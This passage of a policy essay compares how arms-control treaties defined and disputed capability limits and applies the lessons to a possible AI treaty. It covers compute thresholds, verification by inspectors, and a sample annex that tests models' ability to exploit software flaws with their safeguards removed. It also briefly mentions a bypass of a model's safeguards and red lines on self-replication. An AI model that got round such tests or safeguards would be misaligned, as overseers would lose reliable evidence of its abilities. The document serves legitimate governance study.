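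It would be better to divide the question among a panel of experts, the Secretary and a judge. The experts, who would have security clearance and no stake in the companies, could report within days on what the model does when someone uses the bypass and on what the agreed baseline can do. The Secretary, a political appointee, would decide whether the difference was large enough for an order, and the department would have to explain in writing any disagreement with the panel. A judge would check the decision against the statute and the panel's findings. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a rival bill that would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. That would involve more officials,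 but none of them is independent of the President.

### What would settle the disagreement

It would be most useful to measure how long it takes to check a report that a model's safeguards have been bypassed. An organiser could send CAISI and several independent laboratories sealed reports of bypasses, some serious and some trivial, and record how long each took to tell them apart. If they were nearly always right within two days, there would be little need for long orders without a hearing, because a court could wait for the result or issue a five-day order in the meantime. If they needed three weeks, a rule that nobody may act until a judge is convinced would leave dangerous models available for most of that time.

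The government could also publish its file on Fable 5, with the working details of the bypass removed. The file would show whether officials had evidence that the technique reached beyond the flaws in Amazon's report. Such evidence would make the June order a good argument for letting officials act first and explain later. If they had only a list of flaws that Claude Haiku 4.5 could also exploit, the order would be a good argument for requiring written reasons beforehand.

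## How arms-control treaties have defined capability limits and disputed them

Anthropic and the Commerce Department were subject to the same courts, but two states that disagree about a treaty usually have no judge. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states accept its jurisdiction, and the nuclear powers rarely do. States instead argue with each other, sometimes for decades, and one that loses patience can leave the treaty. A definition that works in court may therefore fail between states, because each interprets the words for itself and has to convince a rival that its measurements are right.

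Four arms-control treaties set capability limits that have been disputed. One uses a number, one a verbal description, one a purpose combined with lists, and one a term its drafters left undefined.

| Treaty | Limit | Main disputes | How the parties can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | No "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles" for weapons outside the permitted defences | What counts as a test of such a capability; whether the limit covers new technology | By agreement, with a standing commission to work out details |
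| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | No underground nuclear weapon test above 150 kilotons | Whether Soviet tests exceeded the limit | By agreement between the two states |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | No toxic chemicals except for permitted purposes; extra controls on listed ones | Dangerous agents missing from the lists; the meaning of "law enforcement" | A fast procedure for the lists; any party can block a change to the treaty itself |
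| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | No nuclear explosions | Whether very small tests count, and whether anyone is conducting them | A conference at which any party can block a change |

### How 150 kilotons became 467

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited US and Soviet underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The figure mainly reflected which tests the Pentagon wanted to keep. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts that the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. His Secretary of State then raised the offer to 150 overnight because the Defense Secretary would accept nothing lower.

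At first neither country could put instruments at the other's test site, so each relied on distant seismometers. Estimating an explosion's size, or yield, takes two steps. Analysts first calculate a magnitude from the waves that pass through the body of the Earth:

*m* = log(*A*/*T*) + *C*

Here *A* is the size of the recorded ground movement, *T* is the time one wave takes to pass, and *C* is a correction for distance. Analysts then convert the magnitude into kilotons with a formula fitted to explosions of known yield. The Americans had such data mainly from their site in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the wave. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that transmits waves well.

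Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give a formula for each site, where *Y* is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10:

Semipalatinsk: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*

If the Soviet Union sets off exactly 150 kilotons at Semipalatinsk, the logarithm of the yield is about 2.176 and the magnitude is 6.082. An American analyst who puts that magnitude into the Nevada formula gets log *Y* = (6.082 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.669, or about 467 kilotons, so a lawful test appears to be more than three times the limit.

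American officials had reason to expect this overestimate. In 1965 they set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, and the Nevada formula put it at 300 kilotons. In 1977 the government accepted that it had to correct for the difference between the sites. But *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) reports that it subtracted only 0.2 from Soviet magnitudes when the evidence pointed to at least 0.40. In the example, subtracting 0.4 brings the estimate back to 150 kilotons, while subtracting 0.2 leaves it at 264.

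According to van der Vink and Paine, the Air Force's scientific advisers chose the low correction because they wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. Such a margin makes sense for deciding which tests to examine more closely, but it is a bad basis for accusing a country of breaking a treaty, because it makes legal tests near the limit look illegal.

### Accusations, and a test that came out too high

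For most of the 1980s, the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, and it had some evidence. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued in 1984 that Soviet yields had nearly doubled within a year of Washington lowering its estimates, as if Moscow were testing what it could get away with. Magnitudes did rise after 1976, from about 5.8 to 6.2. Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh put the five largest recent tests at about 175 kilotons on average, though they thought small errors in the formula or differences in the rock could explain the excess.

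The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kilotons. The same methods put about as many American tests above the limit. If a country tests repeatedly at exactly 150 kilotons, about half its tests will have central estimates above the limit, and the study concluded that the Soviet pattern was consistent with compliance. Van der Vink directed the study, so his later paper is not independent of it. But the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designed American nuclear weapons and had no obvious reason to excuse the Soviet Union, had given the Senate a similar assessment in 1987.

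Officials also misused the measurement error. Seismologists described their estimates as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. That was possible, but a state could not count on this to cheat, because a 300-kiloton test had only about a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or less. If the errors were independent, the chance of two such tests both doing so was about 1 in 1,600. An error in the correction for the test site was more dangerous, because it would affect every test alike and a state that knew about it could exploit it.

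To remedy this, the treaty required each side to give the other the true yields of two past or future tests in each distinct part of its sites, so that the other could calibrate its formulas. But this exchange would begin only after ratification, and the Senate held back ratification partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough. The exchange took place in June 1988, twelve years after both countries had begun to observe the limit.

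The 150-kiloton limit also relied on vague wording. Weapon designers can't predict a yield exactly, so the two governments agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations, although they would justify consultations. *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, prints the whole understanding, which gives no figure for "slight". Fred Iklé, the US arms control director, learned of an earlier oral version only in 1976. In his *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (1976), he called that version "too loose" and asked for tighter criteria, but the later understanding was no tighter. The negotiators probably had little choice, because without some allowance an accidental yield of 152 kilotons would have breached the treaty, and a fixed allowance of ten kilotons would in effect have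 raised the limit to 160.

In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's site. The Americans favoured CORRTEX, which uses an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast it shortens indicates the yield. At the Nevada test on August 17, CORRTEX gave 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. Soviet seismologists estimated 140 kilotons from distant seismic readings, a method the US government had dismissed as unreliable. American officials said the test was clearly below the threshold. They were probably right, but for years their government had treated similar readings of Soviet tests as signs of cheating.

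In June 1990 the two sides agreed on a new protocol. It let each side use the cable method for tests planned above 50 kilotons, inspect the site for those above 35, and have access to seismic stations in the other's territory. The treaty entered into force that December, sixteen years after it was signed. Ifft, who was deputy head of the original US delegation, writes in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that the Soviets monitored two American tests before testing stopped and that the Americans never monitored a Soviet one under the new rules.

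Van der Vink and Paine think the long argument over measurement was mostly an excuse by officials who wanted to keep testing and feared that one agreement would lead to a complete ban. Paine worked for an environmental group that supported American seismologists near the Soviet site, so he was not neutral. But their paper quotes a former Reagan defence official who said in 1988 that some colleagues saw CORRTEX's limitations as advantages, because time spent on it would delay a full ban. A better formula would not have persuaded people with that aim. According to Ifft, nobody outside Russia knows whether the Soviets ever exceeded 150 kilotons. Seismologists were still revising the Semipalatinsk formula in *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020).

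### What counted as a missile defence

The ABM Treaty restricted defences against long-range, or "strategic", ballistic missiles, on the theory that neither superpower would attack first if it could not block the retaliation. A missile that shoots down aircraft can look much like one that shoots down warheads, so the treaty also forbade the parties to give non-ABM missiles, launchers or radars "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles", or to test them "in an ABM mode", according to a summary by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear security.

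The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not define "capabilities". Almost any powerful interceptor has some slight chance of hitting a warhead, so a strict reading would have banned good air defences, while a loose one would have banned very little. Testing was easier to observe, and disputes soon centred on it. In 1973 and 1974, American intelligence saw the radar of the SA-5, a Soviet air-defence system, apparently tracking strategic missiles in flight. The Soviet Union answered that it was using the radar for range safety and instrumentation, which the treaty permitted. The activity stopped soon after the United States raised it in early 1975.

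The two countries' standing commission then clarified the phrase "tested in an ABM mode" in an agreed statement of November 1, 1978. Buchheim (1978), in *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim*, explained for the American side that the phrase would not apply to radars built and used only as instruments for testing weapons. Since each side might doubt the other's account of what a radar was for, the statement added a physical limit. If their "potential" exceeded three million, large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, could serve as such instruments only at agreed test ranges. Potential is the average power in watts multiplied by the antenna's area in square metres, so a radar with 30,000 watts and a 100-square-metre antenna is exactly at the limit.

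A more damaging dispute over the word "currently" began in 1985. Article II of the ABM Treaty, in the copy published by the Luxembourg archive CVCE, defines an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. The Reagan administration, which wanted to develop lasers and other new defences under its Strategic Defense Initiative, argued that this definition covered only the kinds of equipment that existed in 1972. A separate agreed statement said the parties would discuss limits on systems using "other physical principles", and such discussions would be unnecessary if the treaty already restricted those systems. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* defended this broad reading and called the text "at best ambiguous".

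Opponents of the broad reading replied that Article II defined a system by its function and listed the equipment of 1972 only as examples. On this narrow reading, the treaty's ban on developing or testing space-based defences also covered lasers, and the promised discussions concerned fixed land-based systems, where the treaty left more room. The narrow reading seems more natural, since "currently" would be an odd word in a closed list. Congress restricted money for tests that depended on the broad reading, and the Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow one in 1993. If an AI definition lists today's dangerous abilities, its drafters could avoid a similar dispute by stating whether the list is complete.

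By then the United States wanted better defences against shorter-range missiles, and Russia feared that they would also work against its strategic ones. In 1997 the two sides agreed on numerical limits, summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*. An interceptor with a speed of up to 3 kilometres per second would be lawful if nobody tested it against targets faster than 5 kilometres per second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres. (Intercontinental missiles travel at about 7 kilometres per second.) Faster interceptors were subject to the same limits on test targets and could not be based in space, but each country still had to decide for itself whether such a system complied with the treaty. This left the United States to judge the systems that Russia cared about most.

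The agreement never took effect because President Clinton did not submit it to the Senate. After thirty years of clarification, the United States no longer wanted the limit and left the treaty in 2002.

Restricting tests limited capability to some extent, because a general would hesitate to rely on an interceptor that had never hit anything like its intended target. An AI model, by contrast, acquires its abilities during training whether or not anybody tests for them, so a ban on testing dangerous abilities would leave them in place and remove the evidence that they exist.

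### A purpose and a set of lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats a toxic chemical as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and the exception applies only if the chemical's type and quantity fit those purposes. This rule, known as the general purpose criterion, covers all toxic chemicals, including any not yet invented. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. Chlorine is therefore lawful in a water treatment plant but is a chemical weapon in a bomb.

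An inspector can't see a purpose, however, so the Convention adds three lists, called schedules, that determine what states must declare and what inspectors may visit. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few or no peaceful uses, such as sarin, and a state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Chlorine is on none of the lists, but it is still unlawful to use it, or any other unlisted chemical, as a weapon.

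Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents in secret from the 1970s. In March 2018, attackers used one that was still missing from the schedules to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied responsibility. The general criterion already made the attack illegal, but the routine system of declarations and inspections did not specifically cover the unlisted agent. Western governments had avoided discussing these agents in public, partly because publishing their structures could help others make them. An AI treaty that listed dangerous abilities in useful detail would face the same difficulty.

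The Convention makes its lists easier to change than its main text. The 41-member Executive Council can recommend a technical change, which takes effect unless a member state objects within 90 days. If a state objects, the conference of all members decides. In January 2019 the Council backed a proposal from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands to add two families of Novichok agents. Russia proposed additions of its own. The conference adopted the joint proposal and a revised version of Russia's by consensus on November 27, 2019. The additions were the first since the Convention entered into force in 1997, and they took effect on June 7, 2020, more than two years after the attack.

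The new entries describe families of chemicals by their structure, so that a chemist cannot evade them by changing a few atoms. They were still too narrow to cover the agent used to poison the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020, less than three months after the treaty's parties had tried to close the gap. The Convention's own laboratories confirmed that this agent resembled the newly listed ones but was not on the list. The treaty covered the attack only because of its general criterion.

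The criterion has a weakness because states can disagree about purposes. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol of fentanyl-like drugs into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia regarded this as law enforcement, which the treaty permits. In December 2021 the treaty's members decided, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that using such drugs as aerosols is inconsistent with the law enforcement exception. Russia voted against the decision, and no court can compel it to accept that interpretation.

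This design would be attractive for AI, with a general ban on dangerous uses and a list of abilities that trigger inspection, but inspectors could not use quantity as evidence of purpose, as they partly can under the Convention. A laboratory that tests antidotes could plausibly need ten grams of nerve agent for research, but not ten tonnes. An AI developer can supply both a hospital and a weapons programme with a single copy of a model, and the copy looks the same in either case.

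### Zero, without a definition

Article I of the *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but never defines an explosion. At first the nuclear powers wanted to allow very small tests, but their preferred limits ranged from about two kilograms of TNT equivalent to more than 100 tonnes. In August 1995 France and the United States backed a complete ban, which the other nuclear powers eventually accepted.

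American negotiators thought a technical definition was unnecessary and would probably cause trouble. It would have needed to separate banned explosions from permitted experiments, including laser fusion, which releases nuclear energy in tiny bursts. Any boundary would have restarted the argument about explosion size, and an exact one might have revealed something about weapon design. The treaty therefore relied on a shared understanding that it banned nuclear explosions of any size.

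The United States interprets the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty as a ban on any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. If 100 neutrons in one generation lead to 90 in the next, the reaction dies out, and the United States considers the experiment "subcritical" and lawful. If they lead to 110, the reaction grows, and after a hundred generations it is nearly 14,000 times as large. This distinction is clear in physics but hard to verify, because a supercritical test can release less energy than a firecracker, too little for any instrument outside the country to detect.

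Even larger tests can be hard to distinguish from mining blasts. Khalturin and colleagues put the greatest magnitude that an explosion of *Y* tonnes in hard rock normally produces at 2.45 + 0.73 log *Y*. A one-tonne nuclear test would therefore reach about 2.45 at most. A 100-tonne mining blast could in theory reach 3.9, but mining companies set off their charges in sequence, which typically reduces the magnitude by 1.5 to 2 units, to between 1.9 and 2.4. Magnitude alone would not distinguish such a blast from the nuclear test, and industry sets off thousands of blasts of roughly this size each year. The treaty organisation says that its monitoring network can detect nuclear tests down to about 500 tonnes. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that there would always be some level below which seismic monitoring could not give high confidence. It added that a complete ban might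 still be worth having if nobody could gain much from the tests that escaped detection.

This gap has prolonged the dispute. When the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, opponents repeatedly argued that nobody could verify it. In *False and Misleading Claims About Verification During the Senate Debate* (2000), Sykes, a seismologist who had been on the 1974 delegation, replied that treaty opponents had been making such claims for 45 years. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not observing the zero standard, which Russia denied. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted to match the United States, which had signed the treaty but never ratified it. In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with others. In February 2026 a senior State Department official accused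 China of carrying out a secret explosive test in June 2020. China rejected the accusation, and the treaty organisation said its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. This did not support the accusation, but it could not clear China either, because the network would not have detected a small enough test.

The treaty has not entered into force because it lacks required ratifications from the United States, China, Russia and six other states. Its inspectors therefore cannot visit suspicious sites. Setting the limit at zero ended the negotiation over how large a test to allow, but states now argue about what counts as an explosion and how to detect one.

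### Where software is different

All sides in the dispute over Soviet nuclear test yields were trying to measure the same quantity, the energy released by an explosion. Scientists with access to the site and the debris can narrow such a disagreement a great deal. Dangerous capability in an AI model has no comparable measure. Two states could test the same model competently and report different results because they chose different tasks, baselines or levels of effort.

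Seismic corrections also stay valid longer than AI test results. Once seismologists knew how the rock at Semipalatinsk transmitted waves, they could apply that knowledge to every later test there. An AI developer can retrain a model or give it new tools within days, and earlier results may then no longer hold. Seismometers can detect a large explosion from another continent, but a model emits no signal of its abilities. A state that wanted to check a rival's model would need access to it, or would have to rely on something more visible but less accurate, such as the computing power used to develop it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds a similar trade-off among conditions for relaxing an AI agreement, where those that states can verify most easily tend to track the risk less well.

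The 1988 experiment would be easier to repeat with software than with bombs. Two governments could run the between-laboratory comparison proposed earlier on harmless reference models, and would find any consistent bias before they argued about a consequential model.

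## What a treaty on AI capabilities would have to define

No treaty yet limits the capabilities of AI models, but pressure for one is growing. On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). President Trump had just met Xi Jinping and said the two "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". China's account of the meeting added little detail, according to jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). These remarks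 leave open which capabilities the rules would cover and how anyone would measure them.

### Red lines that still need definitions

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN in September 2025, asked governments to agree on binding prohibitions by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it. Its organisers, two non-profit groups, report that the same six dangers came up at all their workshops: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and harm to children. Because the organisers convened the workshops themselves, this is weaker evidence of worldwide agreement than it sounds, but it still seems fairly easy to agree on which dangers to worry about.

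The campaign endorses no particular wording and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats, but it gives examples. One would ban the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, including by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in a way that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles". The example does not specify whose patching cycle counts, though browser makers may repair a flaw in days and a hospital may take months to install the repair. Rival governments could also easily disagree about whether OpenAI's release of Astra, with stronger safeguards, was "uncontrolled".

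Another example would ban systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". This could cover any model able to copy itself without approval, which might include many ordinary agents with access to their own files. It could also cover only models that operate without such approval, in which case a developer could comply by signing an authorization form.

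Governments have mostly avoided defining dangerous capabilities by banning uses instead. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. Their prohibitions address uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as capabilities. Only 22% of all the provisions in the study are in binding law. Many states would therefore enter treaty negotiations without a capability definition of their own.

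### A draft that counts operations

The most detailed treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to cause a catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its compute limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

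The draft leaves training runs of up to 10^22 operations unrestricted. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and larger runs are banned. For models that already exist when the agreement starts, further training above 10^23 is banned. The 10^24 limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold, and training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already taken three times that limit.

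The authors chose low limits because "nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous AI capability levels". They would prefer to limit capability directly, but say that no one can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. In an earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, they admit that they are not policymakers and are not well versed in international law.

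The draft is quite precise about how to count operations. It converts them to a standard number format and uses the higher of the converted and actual totals, so a developer can't reduce the count by changing formats. But its definitions don't specify whether successive rounds of further training on the same model count together. Eleven rounds of 9 × 10^22 operations would add up to almost 10^24 without any of them reaching the 10^23 limit, although inspectors could refuse to approve the later rounds. The draft leaves other details, such as a more exact definition of AI chips, to unwritten annexes.

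| Part of the definition | Global Call's example on unknown flaws | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws faster than defenders repair them | Planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity |
| Test | Missing | A count of training operations, which does not test the ability |
| Passing level | "Systematically", with no figure | 10^24 operations, or 10^23 for further training of existing models |
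| Baseline | The speed of repairs, without specifying whose | None, because a count of operations does not need one |
| Date or version | Missing | No fixed date; a technical body can change the limits |
| Decision-maker | National regulators and a treaty body that does not exist yet | The technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto |

Parties that count operations still have to measure capability. The technical body can pause a run if it sees "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", a phrase the draft does not define. It can also test models to decide whether the limits need to change. They probably would, because training becomes three times as efficient each year, according to an estimate the authors cite. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. This restriction is much broader, and its wording is also vague. The part of the definition quoted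 in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) covers methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance".

### What is harder between states

Since no court can force rival powers to appear, the MIRI draft sends disputes to an Executive Council. A state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. But the Council decides by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so a finding against either country would need that country's own agreement.

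The stakes are also much higher than in a dispute with a company. The draft lets a state take "Protective Actions" on credible evidence of a violation, including, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. A disagreement over how many operations a data centre performed could in principle lead to a military strike, so the definitions have to meet a higher standard than those in a law enforced by fines.

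Rivals also have good reasons to keep both their models and their tests secret. A state that hands over a copy of its best model gives away the ability it is trying to control. A hacking test built from unpublished software flaws would reveal those flaws to the other side, and a biology test might reveal what a state's weapons experts know. Within one country, a regulator can order a developer to hand over its model and can give the testers security clearance, but neither rival would give the other's officials those powers.

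Translation is a further problem because major treaties often have several official texts with equal authority, and international law presumes that a term means the same in each. Jacquesthibs describes a recent Chinese warning about an "intelligence explosion", a phrase that some Chinese readers understand more loosely as an "intelligence burst". Chinese also uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so a duty to evaluate safety could be read as a duty to look for spies and leaks. A treaty could avoid most of these problems by using a number or a computer file containing a test.

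Amending a treaty is usually slow because governments have to approve amendments at home. The MIRI draft avoids this delay by letting the head of the technical body change the compute limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. This is fast enough for AI, but every country outside the Council would be bound by changes it had no vote on. India or France might reasonably refuse to join on those terms.

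States will also want to know how they can leave the treaty. The MIRI draft requires a year's notice and the surrender or destruction of large chip clusters. Finke recommends four months' notice, roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. Finke also thinks that members might be able to withdraw under the general law of treaties if an outsider had a realistic chance of overtaking them, because this could count as a fundamental change of circumstances. Members would then have to judge the capability of a model they probably could not test.

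### What inspectors could check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines three tasks: locating AI chips, checking that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirming that the results of a model evaluation are authentic.

Chips are the easiest to check because a few companies make most of them. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras right away if governments let them in. Finding a secret stock of chips is harder, so Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of relying on satellites to spot hidden data centres.

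Inspectors could use compute accounting to rule out a banned training run. The operator declares what its chips did, and inspectors check those declarations and calculate how much computing remains unexplained. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site has 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their rated speed. They perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in 30 days. If inspectors can confirm 95% of this work, about 6.4 × 10^23 operations remain unexplained, too few for a training run above a limit of 10^24. After two months, the unexplained total reaches 1.3 × 10^24, which is enough. If the limit were 10^26, it would take 13 years to accumulate enough. A lower limit therefore requires inspectors to confirm a much larger share of the computing.

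*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to get such evidence. Three use hardware: security features inside chips, devices that monitor the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. States could begin with these human sources. The hardware needs substantial further research, and until that is done, Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around it. The six methods apply to projects that use thousands of chips for months, so they would not cover a specialised biology model trained on a few dozen chips.

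Capability is the hardest to verify. A chip with a secure area could run an evaluation using only code that both states had approved, and could confirm that the tested model is the one in use. Current chips may not withstand an attack by a well-funded state, according to Scher and Thiergart. Another difficulty is that the model's owner would have to approve a test without seeing its questions. The owner might approve the program that runs the test and limits what leaves the secure area, while the questions stay encrypted, but it would have to trust that the questions were fair.

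Even perfect verification would only establish that a score is real. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could confirm that a model scored below a set figure, but someone would still have to work out whether that figure addressed the danger. Inspectors would also learn nothing from the test about a second model that the state had not declared.

Drafters who care about capability keep using compute as the measure because it is easier to verify. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count without seeing a model's contents, while a capability test requires access to the model itself, which is a developer's most closely guarded asset. But a treaty based on compute could miss a dangerous model that needs little of it, as domestic laws already can.

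### Four designs

The most obvious compromise is a compute limit with exceptions based on capability. The MIRI draft allows training runs above the limit for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars if the technical body considers them safe. A developer that wants such an exception has a reason to provide evidence that its run is safe. An exception that restricted small models with dangerous abilities would depend on another state discovering one and making an accusation.

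A treaty could instead contain a general prohibition and leave the details to a technical annex that the parties can change by a simpler procedure, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Only technical changes should be quick, but for AI they are hard to separate from political ones. For example, replacing an outdated test is a technical change, but raising the level of risk that everyone must accept is political, even if an expert does it by editing a table in the annex.

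A joint testing body could apply the annex. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body tests models in its own or monitored facilities and may give governments a summary, but no state gets access to another's model. Such a body would be an attractive target for spies. Finke warns that governments may weigh risks differently from an expert council, for example by worrying more about unemployment than about rogue AI, and may be reluctant to join if the council can overrule them. That is another reason to ask the experts only narrow questions, such as how many systems a model broke into.

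Finally, the parties could set up a consultative commission like the one that clarified parts of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A commission lets governments explain an odd result privately before they accuse each other in public, though it cannot help much if one of them no longer wants the treaty.

A workable treaty would probably use compute to determine which models the parties have to test, an annex to describe the test, technical staff from more than one country to run it, and a commission to handle complaints.

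### One entry in an annex

The example below is meant for a treaty that generally prohibits releasing models able to cause mass casualties or disable essential services. The example covers only attacks on software.

> *Illustration only*
>
> 1. Each Party shall submit for testing every model in its territory trained with more than 10^25 operations, and any other model that another Party names with written reasons.
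> 2. The testing institutes of two Parties shall each test the model in a secure facility in the developer's country, without the model's safeguards. They shall use 200 programs whose makers disclosed serious flaws after the developer had finished training the model. For each program, the model shall receive the unrepaired version and up to 100 million tokens, without internet access.
> 3. No Party shall allow the release of a model that breaks into more of these programs than the reference model does. The Parties shall choose the reference model and any replacement unanimously.
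> 4. A break-in counts if one institute recorded it and the other can repeat it from the record. If the institutes disagree about a repetition, three experts from other countries shall decide within 30 days. The Party shall not allow the model's release until they decide.
> 5. If the reference model breaks into fewer than 20 or more than 150 of the programs, the technical body shall introduce a new set within 90 days. The old set remains in use until it does. A Party may object to the new set by applying to the commission, but the new set applies while the commission considers the objection.

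The reference model would be the most capable model the parties agree to allow, so each party could hold a copy. They would test it on the same programs as each new model and count its break-ins the same way.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference model breaks into 40 of the 200 programs in 2027. Software makers then use AI to remove the easier flaws, and by 2029 the reference model breaks into only 12, too few for the test to distinguish models reliably. The technical body switches to easier programs. The reference model breaks into 45 of them, so 45 becomes the new passing level without negotiation. This quick procedure is acceptable because the tolerated level of ability hasn't changed. To allow more dangerous models, the parties would have to replace the reference model, which needs unanimity.

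Suppose the two institutes disagree about a new model. The developer's country reports 31 break-ins and the rival reports 58, while the reference model stands at 45. The rival may have found more only because it tried harder. Under the fourth paragraph, the developer's country reruns the rival's 58 recorded attacks and finds that 52 work. The model is therefore over the limit, and nobody has to decide which institute's methods were better. If the rival had secretly helped the model, the record should contain evidence of it, and the experts could examine the disputed attacks.

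Using flaws disclosed after training also spares both governments from revealing flaws they have been saving for their own spies. At $50 per million tokens, running the model would cost each institute at most $1 million, which anyone building a frontier model could afford.

The entry has weaknesses. A state could conceal a model, so the entry depends on chip inspections to find large training runs. It covers a model's release, but not its theft or its use by a government's own hackers. The experts' decision would be no easier to enforce than any other international ruling, although ignoring it would be a clear breach. The most important weakness is that the method for settling disputes relies on repeating a recorded attack on a program. An institute could not safely test a plan for releasing a pathogen, so a biology entry would need another method, and nobody has a good one yet.

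### A trial before the treaty

To reach an agreement, MIRI suggests that the United States and China jointly test their verification methods before they accept binding limits. The two countries could also run the between-laboratory comparison proposed earlier, starting with models that anyone can download so that neither side would have to share secrets.

Each country's institute would apply the same annex entry to 20 such models, ten from each country. It would be encouraging if the institutes agreed on whether 19 of the 20 were above or below the limit, unless each institute also tended to score its own country's models lower.

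In the next stage, both institutes would test one unreleased model from each country in a secure facility. This would show whether governments will accept the access that a capability test requires. If they did, and the repeated attacks settled most disagreements, a treaty could include a capability limit for hacking while still relying on compute limits elsewhere. If the tests worked on downloadable models but governments refused access to unreleased ones, better tests would not solve the problem, and compute would remain the only limit they could check.
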